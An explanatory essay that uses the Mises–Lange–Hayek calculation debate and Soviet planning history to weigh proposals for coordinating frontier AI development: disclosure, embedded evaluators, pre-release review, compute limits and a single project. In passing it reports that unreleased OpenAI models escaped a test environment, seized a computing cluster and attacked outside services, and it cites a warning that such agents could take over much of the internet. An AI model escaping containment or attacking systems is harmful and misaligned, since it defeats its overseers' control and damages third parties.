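# What the economic calculation debate implies for central coordination of AI development

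## What central coordination of AI development would mean

The economic calculation debate was a dispute among economists, most active between the 1920s and the 1940s, over whether a central authority could allocate an economy's resources without market prices. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, both of the Austrian school, argued that no authority could do it well, while Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, argued that one could. In 2026 people are using the same arguments about artificial intelligence because companies and governments are discussing whether someone should control how fast it advances. Critics reply that nobody could know enough to do so.

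Central coordination of AI development is any arrangement in which one authority, or several acting under a common rule, limits or directs what AI developers do. This covers both a duty to publish safety tests and a state laboratory that employs every leading researcher, so a decisive objection to the laboratory may barely apply to the duty to publish. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

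### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run the network on enormous quantities of text, code and images, measure its errors and adjust the numbers to reduce them. They then train it further on tasks that people or other programs grade. Training takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a customer's question.

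*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates who has the world's AI chips, measured by how many Nvidia H100 processors would provide the same computing power. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, probably had a little over 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta were the five best-equipped developers, and together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The figures are tentative, and those for Google and Meta are close to guesses because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing what people see in their feeds.

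Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. The same data show that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from such companies, and that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the total. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that the leading developers use, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. An authority that wanted to count chips would therefore have to deal with only a few companies. It would find it harder to determine how the chips were being used, because the same hardware can train a frontier model, serve a small one or predict protein structures.

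Chips need electricity, which is hard to hide. OpenAI reported that its data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out the company's chip count from those figures, which suggests that outsiders can roughly estimate a developer's total compute from its power capacity. Compute also has a market price. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one whole data centre and part of another that its rival xAI had built for its own use.

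Data, researchers and experiments are harder to list. Developers collect text from the web, license more of it and increasingly generate it with models. Researchers then run many experiments, most of them far smaller than the final training run, to find out which data, designs and training methods work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides this research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. AI systems now do a growing part of both. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one trial on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. IFP considers the evidence on taste less clear than the evidence on engineering, and a single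 trial against two people is thin evidence. If the trend holds, though, an inspector could see more of the research, because an AI system's experiments leave logs, unlike most of a researcher's hunches.

### Forms of coordination, by how much the authority must know

An authority needs to know least when it only requires developers to disclose what they are doing. It still has to decide what to ask for and employ people who can understand the answers. IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose incidents and how they manage the risks of automated AI research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is lighter still. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies are to monitor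 their models, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and report the results to an independent committee of their own board.

In a more intrusive version, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would have badges, desks and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the arrangement, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

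Under pre-release review, a developer must submit a finished model before selling access to it, and the authority may refuse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June 2026 for governments to have this kind of legal power. The authority then has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, which takes tests and a threshold. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets thresholds. According to Ackerman's hostile account in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), regulators would step in where a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Such figures are easy to write into a statute, but judging whether a model will exceed them requires forecasting what strangers will do with it. Review at release also misses whatever happens earlier. In July 2026,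 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

A limit on training compute forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. To enforce it, the authority must know where the large concentrations of chips are and how long they run one job, everywhere the rule applies, but it doesn't need to understand what the developer hopes to learn. Enforcing a limit still seems to take more knowledge overall than reviewing models, because a reviewer can wait for developers to bring models in, while the enforcer has to find the runs that nobody reports. Someone must also set the limit by guessing how much danger comes with a given amount of compute, and that guess will become outdated. Epoch AI points out that companies can keep researching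 and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Rules on how companies use their compute require the authority to distinguish between workloads, which are single jobs on the chips, such as training runs, experiments or answering customers' requests. IFP suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies that pass a threshold reasons to move chips and people into safety research or wider use of existing models. Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule for itself. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter. An inspector checking either rule would have to distinguish capabilities research, which makes models more able, from safety research that may use the same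 model, chips and staff.

The most demanding form is a single project that directs the research itself. Its managers would choose the experiments and assign chips and people to them. They would need research taste as well as everything the lighter forms require, and they would have no rival laboratory from whose results they might learn that they had chosen badly. Nationalizing the AI companies, as Ackerman advocates, could lead to such a project, although a government could also own several laboratories and let them compete.

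A pause is a very strict limit on training compute, or a very strict rule on the use of compute, so it does not need a separate place in this order.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They turned to the government because each laboratory thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

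Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. By evening, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace or the general direction of his plan, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the July attack by OpenAI's models had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He does not want to halt training. His plan starts with the embedded evaluators, then adds common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

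The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety also support coordinated pacing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called it probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further by forcing a pause and banning the most advanced systems.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's new caution will survive competition. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that included limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The same month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found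 rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's resistance among the obstacles. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their campaign would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the firms already in the lead.

Other opponents doubt that any authority could do the job, even with honest motives. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, policy analyst Adam Thierer made this case against proposals ranging from licensing to nationalization, citing Hayek and the calculation debate.

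### Planning with AI and coordinating AI

These exchanges tend to conflate whether AI could plan an economy with whether an authority could coordinate the development of AI. The first question is whether a capable enough system could do the calculations or gather the information that Mises and Hayek thought no planning office could. Answering either question does not settle the other. Even if a future system could set a sensible price for every product in a country, a regulator might still be unable to find out what a laboratory was training if the laboratory wanted to keep it secret. And even if Hayek was right about economies and always will be, regulators can still ground unsafe aircraft, because doing so does not require planning the economy or even the airline industry. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people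 might judge AI as they judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes.

Coordinating AI development is also a smaller task than planning a whole economy. An economic planner has to find a use for every resource, while a regulator who limits training runs only has to set the limit and enforce it. Developers would still bid against each other for chips under such a limit, as they would under disclosure requirements, pre-release review and most rules on the use of compute. Only a single project would replace bidding among laboratories with a central decision, and even that project could buy its chips at market prices as long as other buyers remained. People who want coordination complain that developers do not pay for the harm a model might do to everybody else, and seldom that the market sends chips to the wrong bidder.

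An authority could use AI systems to read reports, inspect code or monitor data centres. If AI is good at this work, coordinating AI development becomes easier.

### Four tests for any proposal

The calculation debate is most useful here as a source of questions to ask about each proposal, and four of these questions cover most of the issues.

A central authority would need to know how many chips there are and how dangerous each model is. A chip count stays roughly accurate for months, but a judgement about danger can be out of date by the next model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that four years earlier models could hardly produce one working line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. That is a short time in which to pass a law and staff an agency.

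The information a central authority would need is spread among different people, and some of it doesn't exist yet. Cloud companies know how many chips they rent out and to whom, while developers know what the chips are doing. A few researchers may know which line of research will produce results next, partly through tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, so an authority couldn't get that information in advance, even by subpoena.

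Developers may not report truthfully to a central authority. A developer in the lead has an obvious reason to play down the risks of its newest model, and one that is behind has a reason to play up the risks of its rival's. Anthropic conceded, in a post quoted by To Vima, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever carried on during a pause might inherit the lead. Checking whether developers are following the rules can make up for some of this. Employees who disagree with their managers may also report what the managers would leave out, which is one reason IFP wants legal protection for whistleblowers.

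*How much harm does an error do?* An authority can err by allowing too much or by forbidding too much. If it allows too much, the result might be an attack like the one in July, but by models able to do far more damage. If it forbids too much, people lose whatever the delayed models would have done for them. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, gives an example: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that any further delay would let a government that had not slowed down take the lead. The number of laboratories an error affects also matters. If one laboratory misjudges a line of research, the others carry on and may show that it was wrong, but if an authority misjudges it for all of them, there may be nobody left in a position to find out.

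## The arguments of Mises, Lange and Hayek

Mises opened the debate in 1920, Lange answered him in 1936–37, and over the next three decades Hayek wrote several times about what he thought answers like Lange's left out. Some of these arguments, which are easily confused, apply only to a government that owns every factory in the country, while others apply to an ordinary safety regulator.

### Neurath's planning in kind

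Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, had studied how governments ran their economies in wartime. In the First World War, ministries assigned leather, steel and workers to make the boots and shells their armies needed, often with little regard to price. Neurath thought a peacetime government could run the whole economy this way. He argued that an economy exists to give people housing, food, health and leisure, and that neither money nor hours of labour can measure all of these at once. A planning office could instead describe each plan as a list of physical inputs and results. People could then compare the lists as wholes and choose the one they preferred, so the office would not need prices. Economists call this method calculation in kind.

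In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) replied that a government can easily decide without accounts whether it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but needs accounts to decide how to produce the wine, since every method uses up materials and machines that could have made something else. In *Socialist Calculation* (1940), his reply to Lange, Hayek wrote that economists considered the question of calculation in kind settled, although some scientists and engineers still believed in it.

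### Mises on capital goods without prices

Mises did not deny that a socialist country could have money. People would receive coupons for consumer goods and swap what they got, so that a beer drinker could trade away his soft drinks, and these swaps would produce real prices. His argument concerns capital goods, meaning the machines, materials and half-finished products that go into making other things. It runs roughly as follows:

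1. Under socialism the community owns all capital goods, so nobody buys or sells them.
2. Goods that nobody buys or sells have no money prices.
3. Producers can make most things by several methods, each with a different mix of inputs, and they can compare the cost of two mixes only in a common unit such as money.
4. A planner who cannot compare costs cannot tell which method wastes less.
5. Therefore a socialist state cannot direct production rationally.

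Mises's main example is a railway. A new line would save transport costs, but building and maintaining it would take iron, coal, machines and labour. With prices, an accountant can subtract the costs from the savings. Without prices, the government has only lists of tonnes and hours, and has to guess whether the line is worth building. Hayek gave a simpler example in his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection of essays by Pierson, Mises and others that he edited. Two engineers propose different ways of growing the same amount of food. One method leaves a lot of land but few workers for other purposes, and the other leaves many workers but little land. Engineering alone can't determine which method leaves more.

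Marxists proposed the hour of labour as the common unit. Mises tested it on two products, P and Q. Making P takes 8 hours of work and 2 units of a raw material, while making Q takes 9 hours and 1 unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to obtain, so both products take 10 hours in total. But P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce, and a count of labour hours leaves this out. Mises also saw no way to convert hours of skilled work into hours of simple work without looking at what people would pay for the results.

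Mises named several exceptions. The head of a household can survey every step of production and needs no accounts. An economy in which nothing changed could in theory keep repeating what had worked before. Publicly owned firms inside a market economy can calculate because they buy their inputs at market prices and can copy improvements from private firms. Mises also conceded that money measures only what people trade. Someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through the loss of tourists, even though that beauty may be a good reason not to build. Mises thought this limitation mattered little because people could weigh beauty or health directly once they were clear about how much they valued them.

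The most doubtful step in Mises's argument is the claim that capital goods can have prices only if private owners trade them. He considered a state coal syndicate that charges a state iron syndicate for coal, and held that no price could form unless each syndicate owned its equipment, but then the country would no longer be socialist. He gave little argument for this beyond observing that public managers have no personal stake in the business. Someone could accept this point about motives and still think that a planning office can set a usable price for coal.

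### Barone's equations

Enrico Barone, an Italian economist, had already described such an office in 1908, in a paper that Hayek reprinted in the 1935 collection. He began by writing down the conditions that hold in a competitive economy. The price of each product equals its cost:

price of a product = (labour per unit × wage) + (steel per unit × price of steel) + …

The plan must also be physically possible, so for every input the uses have to add up to the supply:

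steel available = steel that people use directly + steel that goes into each product

Further equations describe how much people buy and save at each set of prices, and producers choose the mix of inputs that costs least. With *m* products, *n* productive services such as labour and land, and *n′* kinds of new capital goods, Barone counted 3*m* + 2*n* + 2*n′* unknowns and as many independent equations. In principle, the system therefore determines every price and quantity.

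Barone then imagined a Ministry of Production that owns the land and capital and has abolished money. It keeps its accounts only in "equivalents", the ratios at which people can exchange their work for goods. He showed that if the ministry kept adjusting these ratios until any further change would take more from the losers than it gave the winners, it would reach the same conditions as competition. Each ratio would equal the cost of production, and that cost would be as low as possible. Prices, wages, rent and interest would all come back under other names.

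Lange took this as proof that planning is possible in theory. Barone was less encouraging. He wrote that collecting the data and solving the equations would be gigantic work, but not inconceivable, if every product had a fixed recipe. But recipes are not fixed, and producers can find the cheapest one only through very large experiments, some of which fail. He mocked the socialists who hoped that planning would spare society the waste of failed firms, because a ministry seeking low costs would have to run the same experiments and abandon the failures.

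Hayek's contributions to the collection by Pierson and colleagues added an argument from size. A planner who wanted to match the economy of a competitive market would have to treat each machine as a separate good, with its own location and state of wear. That would mean solving hundreds of thousands of equations at every moment, which he thought nobody could do in a lifetime. Computers now routinely solve systems of that size. Hayek also pointed out that much technical knowledge does not exist in any form that a planner could collect. An engineer has a way of thinking that lets her find a solution when a new problem comes up, and faster computers would not help a planner collect that solution beforehand, because it does not yet exist.

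### Lange's trial-and-error prices

Lange replied to Mises that a price need not come from a sale. Managers only need to know the terms on which one input can replace another, and a planning board can announce those terms. People would still choose their own jobs and how to spend their wages. *Capitalism as socialism*, a later study of the debate, explains that consumer goods and labour would therefore have genuine markets, and only publicly owned resources such as capital goods would have none. The board would set prices for these resources and order managers to take those prices as given, produce by the cheapest method, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise a price if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus.

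Suppose, for example, that at a price *p* buyers want 120 − 2*p* units of some material and managers supply 20 + 3*p*. The board knows neither formula. It starts with a price of 10 and raises it each time by a tenth of the shortage it sees.

| Price | Units wanted | Units supplied | Shortage | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 15 | 90 | 65 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 85 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
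| 18.75 | 82.5 | 76.25 | 6.25 | 0.625 |

The price approaches 20, at which buyers want 80 units and managers supply 80. The shortage is five times the distance between the current price and 20, so changing the price by a tenth of the shortage closes half of that distance in each round. If the board added four tenths of the shortage instead, the price would jump from 10 to 30 and back to 10 forever, and with a larger correction the swings would grow. The board can do without the formulas, but it needs some idea of how strongly people respond to prices.

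Lange later wrote, in an essay on computers, that this procedure had refuted Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins, since trial and error finds the solution to Barone's equations without anyone having to solve them. This seems right as a reply to the argument from size. The procedure also answers Mises to a considerable extent, because the board's prices would let a manager compare the costs of two methods even though no private owner had ever traded the material.

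### Hayek on knowledge of time and place

Hayek thought examples like this one leave out the difficulty. Everyone in the example already knows what the material is and what it is for. Supply and demand stay the same while the board corrects the material's price, and the managers honestly follow the board's instructions.

Suppose instead that buyers want 10 more units in every round than they did in the round before. The right price then rises by 2 each time. The board's price never catches up: it settles at 4 below the right one, and there is a permanent shortage of 20 units. A real economy has a very large number of such prices, and Hayek argued in 1935 that almost any change in one of them would require changes in hundreds of others. Market prices lag behind events as well, so the example does not prove that the board would do worse. For that Hayek needed a reason to think that people in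 a market respond to changes sooner or better than a board can, and Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, supplied one:

1. The best use of resources depends partly on particular, passing facts, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty.
2. These facts are scattered among many people, and statistics cannot carry them to a central office, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality.
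3. The people who know such facts also need to know how scarce other things have become, but they do not need to know why.
4. They can learn this from prices.
5. Therefore an economy makes fuller use of what its members know if it leaves decisions to the people on the spot and lets prices connect them.

Hayek gives the example of tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and hardly any of them know why the price rose. No official could have listed all these users, let alone asked each of them how much tin they could spare.

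Lange's board also uses prices and leaves many decisions to local managers, so he and Hayek disagree less than their politics would suggest. They disagree about who changes the price. In a market, a dealer who hears about the mine can raise his price the same day, for that grade of tin in that port. The board has to wait until a shortage shows up in its returns, and it sets one price for everything it classifies as the same good.

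Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command the available scientific knowledge, although somebody then has to choose the experts. His argument is instead about knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. How much of this knowledge an AI regulator needs will vary from one rule to the next.

### Hayek on competition as discovery

In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek argued that some of the knowledge a central planner needs does not exist until firms compete. Better communications might eventually solve the problem of scattered knowledge, but they could not solve this one. Hayek compared competition to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew in advance who would win. Competition is worthwhile only because nobody knows beforehand which products people will want, who can make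 them most cheaply, or which things will be useful and scarce. Rival firms find this out by trying, and most of them are disappointed in some of their plans. An authority that prevents these attempts will never obtain the knowledge, however good its statistics.

In the example, this objection applies to the formulas themselves. The demand formula, 120 − 2*p*, assumes that someone has already invented the material and that buyers have found uses for it. The supply formula, 20 + 3*p*, assumes that managers know the cheapest way to make it. Hayek had argued in 1935 that managers would not know this if each industry were a single state concern. In the closing pages of his essay, reprinted in his *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), he wrote that such a manager could obey an order to charge no more than the necessary cost and still be wasteful, because without a competitor nobody can find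 out what the necessary cost is.

This is the argument that people most want to apply to AI laboratories, and it is the hardest to assess. Hayek himself said that nobody can test it in the cases that matter, because an observer would already need to know the facts to measure how well competition had discovered them. He relied instead on a broad comparison between societies that use competition and societies that do not. That comparison does not help determine whether five laboratories discover much more than three. His lecture was about the discovery of temporary opportunities in trade, and he said in it that he did not wish to discuss competition's role in technological progress, which is the role that matters for frontier AI. Barone's remarks about large experiments, sixty years earlier, come closer to describing what an AI laboratory does.

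### Whether managers would tell the truth

In Lange's scheme, managers follow orders, and Hayek asked what would make them do so and how anyone would know if they didn't. His strongest argument was about risk. Suppose a manager loses money because an invention has made his machines obsolete. The authority must decide whether he took a reasonable chance or was careless, and it has no objective measure of how large the risk was. If it dismisses managers who make losses, only those who never take risks will remain. If another manager promises to get more out of the same plant, the authority must decide whether that promise is reason enough to give him the plant. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's preface to the 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek also expected that Lange's scheme would need an army of controllers to check the managers' figures.

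Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who had studied with Hayek in London and worked for Lange in Chicago, turned these worries into a general theory between about 1960 and the 1970s. He analysed economic systems without classifying them as capitalist or socialist. In his framework, each participant knows something privately, such as his own costs or wants, and sends messages. A rule turns everybody's messages into a decision about who makes and gets what. Hurwicz compared rules by how much the participants have to communicate, measured by how many numbers the messages contain, and by whether anyone can gain by sending a false message. A rule is incentive compatible, in the strictest sense, if each participant does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by reporting anything else, whatever the others do.

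Markets need little communication. Participants only have to state how much they would buy or sell at the current prices, and Hurwicz and others proved that, under standard conditions, no rule can reach efficient results with fewer numbers. Those conditions exclude large economies of scale and harm to outsiders, and frontier AI has a good deal of both. Lange's scheme also needs little communication, because the board announces a price and each manager answers with a quantity.

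Lying is a bigger problem for Lange. Suppose that the managers in the example receive a bonus that grows with their sales revenue, and that they agree to hold back 20 units at every price, so that they supply 3*p* instead of 20 + 3*p*. The board follows its routine and arrives at a price of 24, at which buyers want 72 units and managers supply 72. Revenue rises from 1,600 to 1,728 although the managers produce less. The board's only signal was the shortage, and since the managers have left none at this price, the board concludes that it has found the right one.

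A private cartel could do the same thing. Hurwicz proved a stronger result in 1972. When a limited number of people trade ordinary goods, no rule can at once guarantee an efficient result, leave everyone at least as well off as without trading, and make honesty the best policy for everyone in every case. This holds for markets as much as for planning boards. Having many traders protects a market, because someone who accounts for a tiny share of sales gains almost nothing by misstating what he wants. Frontier AI lacks that protection. When a handful of developers hold most of the relevant facts, each can affect the outcome by what it chooses to report, whether to a customer, a supplier or a regulator.

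### The dispute over who won

For several decades after the war, most economists thought Lange had won. In their account, Mises had claimed that socialist calculation was impossible, Barone had already shown that it was possible in principle, and Hayek had retreated to the weaker claim that it was impracticable. Lange had then shown how to do it in practice. The American economist Don Lavoie rejected this account in his 1985 book *Rivalry and Central Planning*. He argued that Hayek had not retreated, that he and Mises had both regarded the market as a process of rivalry from the start, and that Lange had solved a problem about an unchanging economy that neither of them had thought difficult.

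The texts support Lavoie on the main point. Mises said in 1920 that an economy without change could do without calculation, and he wrote of an "intellectual division of labor" because no single mind could survey all the possibilities of production. Lange's procedure converges only if conditions stay the same for long enough. But Lavoie makes Mises and Hayek sound more alike than they were. Mises wrote that socialism abolishes rational economy, while Hayek said it was illegitimate to call schemes for competition without private ownership impossible in any absolute sense. Hayek saw very serious obstacles and no way around them, but he would not rule out that somebody might find one. Joseph Salerno, another economist of the Austrian school, has argued since the 1990s that Mises's calculation problem is separate from Hayek's knowledge problem and would remain even if a planner had all the scattered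 facts. The distinction is useful here because an authority can easily face one problem without the other.

Lange's own behaviour suggests that he lost confidence in his scheme, but it does not settle the matter, because he may have had reasons other than Hayek's. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange promised in the summer of 1940 to answer Hayek that autumn but did not do so for about 25 years. When a publisher proposed a second edition of his study in 1945, Lange eventually declined because his views had moved so far from it. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange had come to prefer a mixed economy with real markets.

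The fall of the Soviet Union changed more minds than any of these texts. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, write that the collapse discredited central planning for more than a generation, though the hope of reaching socialist ends has survived. It is less clear what the collapse shows about Lange's proposal, since Soviet planners mostly issued production targets rather than following his procedure.

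In a 2017 article on Hayek in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept his picture of the market as a system that processes scattered information. They think it was a great contribution, but they deny that his case for largely unregulated markets follows from it. Prices can also mislead. When traders buy because they expect others to buy, the price may reflect their guesses about one another more than any fact about the asset, and the result can be a bubble.

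Their objection seems correct, and it is especially strong for AI. Hayek showed that prices can spread some kinds of knowledge better than a central office can, but that does not mean they spread all the knowledge that matters. When chips are scarce, a developer who pays the higher rent learns that someone else has a profitable use for the same hardware, but not how likely his next model is to help a stranger attack a hospital. Mises's waterfall example illustrates the same limit, since the accounts do not include the value a thing has to people who do not trade in it.

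### How far each argument reaches

Mises's argument applies where capital goods have no market prices. Chips would still have market prices under most forms of coordination, and even a single state project would fall under Mises's exception for public enterprises as long as the chips had other buyers. The argument would partly apply to a worldwide project that had become the only buyer of frontier chips. Managers at private laboratories also decide how to divide chips among their teams, but unlike a sole buyer, they can compare the results with what the chips would earn if rented out.

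Barone's equations, and Hayek's objection to the number of them, concern all the prices in an economy at once, so they have no bearing on AI regulation. Lange's procedure, however, could be useful even to a regulator with no socialist aims. The regulator could offer a fixed number of permits for large training runs and raise the fee whenever developers asked for more permits than were available. Fixing the number of permits instead of the fee has its own consequences, and the economist Martin Weitzman later analysed this kind of choice.

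Hayek's 1945 argument applies to any authority whose decisions depend on facts that other people hold, including a regulator. It is weak against a ceiling on training compute. It is stronger against a rule that treats safety research differently from capabilities research, because perhaps only three or four people in a laboratory could say what an experiment is for. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires knowledge closer to the scientific kind that Hayek was willing to leave to experts.

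The discovery argument applies to the extent that an authority reduces the number of independent attempts. A compute limit rules out the attempts that need the most compute for everyone, and a single project with no rivals is the extreme case. However, the argument depends on a condition that Hayek stated when he criticized Lange-style managers. He called it "pure illusion" to expect full competition unless those who decide pay for their mistakes. A shopkeeper who misjudges his customers loses his own money, but a developer whose model causes a disaster could not come close to paying for the damage, so Hayek's condition would not be met even without government interference.

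Hurwicz's question about lying applies most widely. It arises even when an agency does no planning and only asks companies to report their test results, as long as a company can gain by distorting them.

Hayek still saw a place for rules. In the 1935 collection he distinguished planning from "a rational legal framework" within which people make their own decisions, and he objected only to planning. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours and requirements for sanitation, provided that the benefits outweighed the costs. He added that the price system does not prevent some harms to other people, such as factory smoke. He wanted such rules to be general, known to everyone in advance, and written so that officials have little discretion over whom they apply to. A published ceiling on training compute fits that description fairly well, and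 much better than a power for officials to refuse the release of one company's model on their own judgement. However, Hayek was thinking of rules that could stand unchanged for years, and an authority that must revise its ceiling every few months will be using its discretion each time.

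## Soviet planning and its computers

Soviet planners mostly allocated goods by quantity, such as a set tonnage of steel for each ministry, rather than adjusting prices as Lange proposed. From the late 1950s, Soviet mathematicians and engineers offered to do this work by computer. The fate of their proposals is some of the best evidence on whether faster calculation would have saved central planning.

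### Material balances

The State Planning Committee (Gosplan) drew up the national plan. For each important product, one of its departments compiled a material balance, a sheet that compared expected supply with expected uses. Kushnirsky, who worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute before he emigrated, described the procedure in *Soviet Planning* (1982). To estimate what industry needed, a department multiplied each user's planned output by a norm, the official amount of input per unit of output. If the norm was 2 tonnes of steel per tractor and the plan called for 1,000 tractors, the tractor makers needed 2,000 tonnes. To estimate what the shops needed, the department started with the previous year's deliveries and corrected them.

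Users usually asked for more than was available, so officials cut their requests down to what they called "satisfied" demand. Each cut led to others. Less steel meant fewer tractors, but also fewer mining machines, so less coal, and then even less steel. Planners did thousands of these calculations by hand, and a change in one balance could affect many industries.

In 1973 Gosplan balanced 1,943 items, which made up about 70% of industrial production, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*. It compiled more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 annual plan and about 400 for the five-year plan that began that year. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, cite an estimate that the industrial ministries and the state supply agency raised the number of products tracked to about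 200,000 by the mid-1980s. The economy then produced some 24 million. Cottrell and Cockshott defend central planning, so they had no reason to exaggerate the gap.

Planners closed the gap by lumping products together, as Hayek had said statisticians must. Rolled steel was a notorious case, because a tonne of one shape is no use to a factory that needs another. A steelworks could fulfil its plan for rolled steel without making the shapes its customers needed. The customers then used whatever arrived, which took more material and made worse products. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* adds that a plan could balance in total and still be inconsistent in detail, so officials kept amending it throughout the year.

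### Input-output arithmetic

Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born American economist, put the whole chain of corrections into one equation. Let *x* be the list of total outputs and *d* the final demand, the amounts that households, the army and other final users are to receive. Let *A* be a table of how much of each good is needed to make one unit of every other good. Total output has to cover both the goods used up in production, *Ax*, and final demand, so *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Solving for output gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

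Suppose there are only two goods, steel and machines. A unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of machines to make, and a unit of machines takes 0.3 of steel and 0.1 of machines. Final users are to get 10 units of steel and 20 of machines. Then:

steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × machines + 10

machines = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × machines + 20

The solution is 25 units of steel and 33.3 of machines. A planner without a computer can approach it in rounds, starting from final demand, adding the inputs needed to make it, then the inputs needed for the larger total, and so on.

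| Round | Steel | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand only | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 26 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 29.8 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 31.5 |
| Exact solution | 25 | 33.3 |

Each round roughly halves the remaining error. A planner who runs out of time after the second round will order 14% too little steel. A computer removes this kind of mistake.

Now suppose that the machine industry reports that it needs 0.4 units of steel per machine when it really needs 0.3. The computer solves the new equations just as precisely, but it orders 30.4 units of steel, about 21% too much. It also orders 7% more machines, because making the extra steel takes machines. The machine industry ends up with about 3.6 units of steel it doesn't need. Planners can't detect the error from the solution, because the two sides of every equation still balance.

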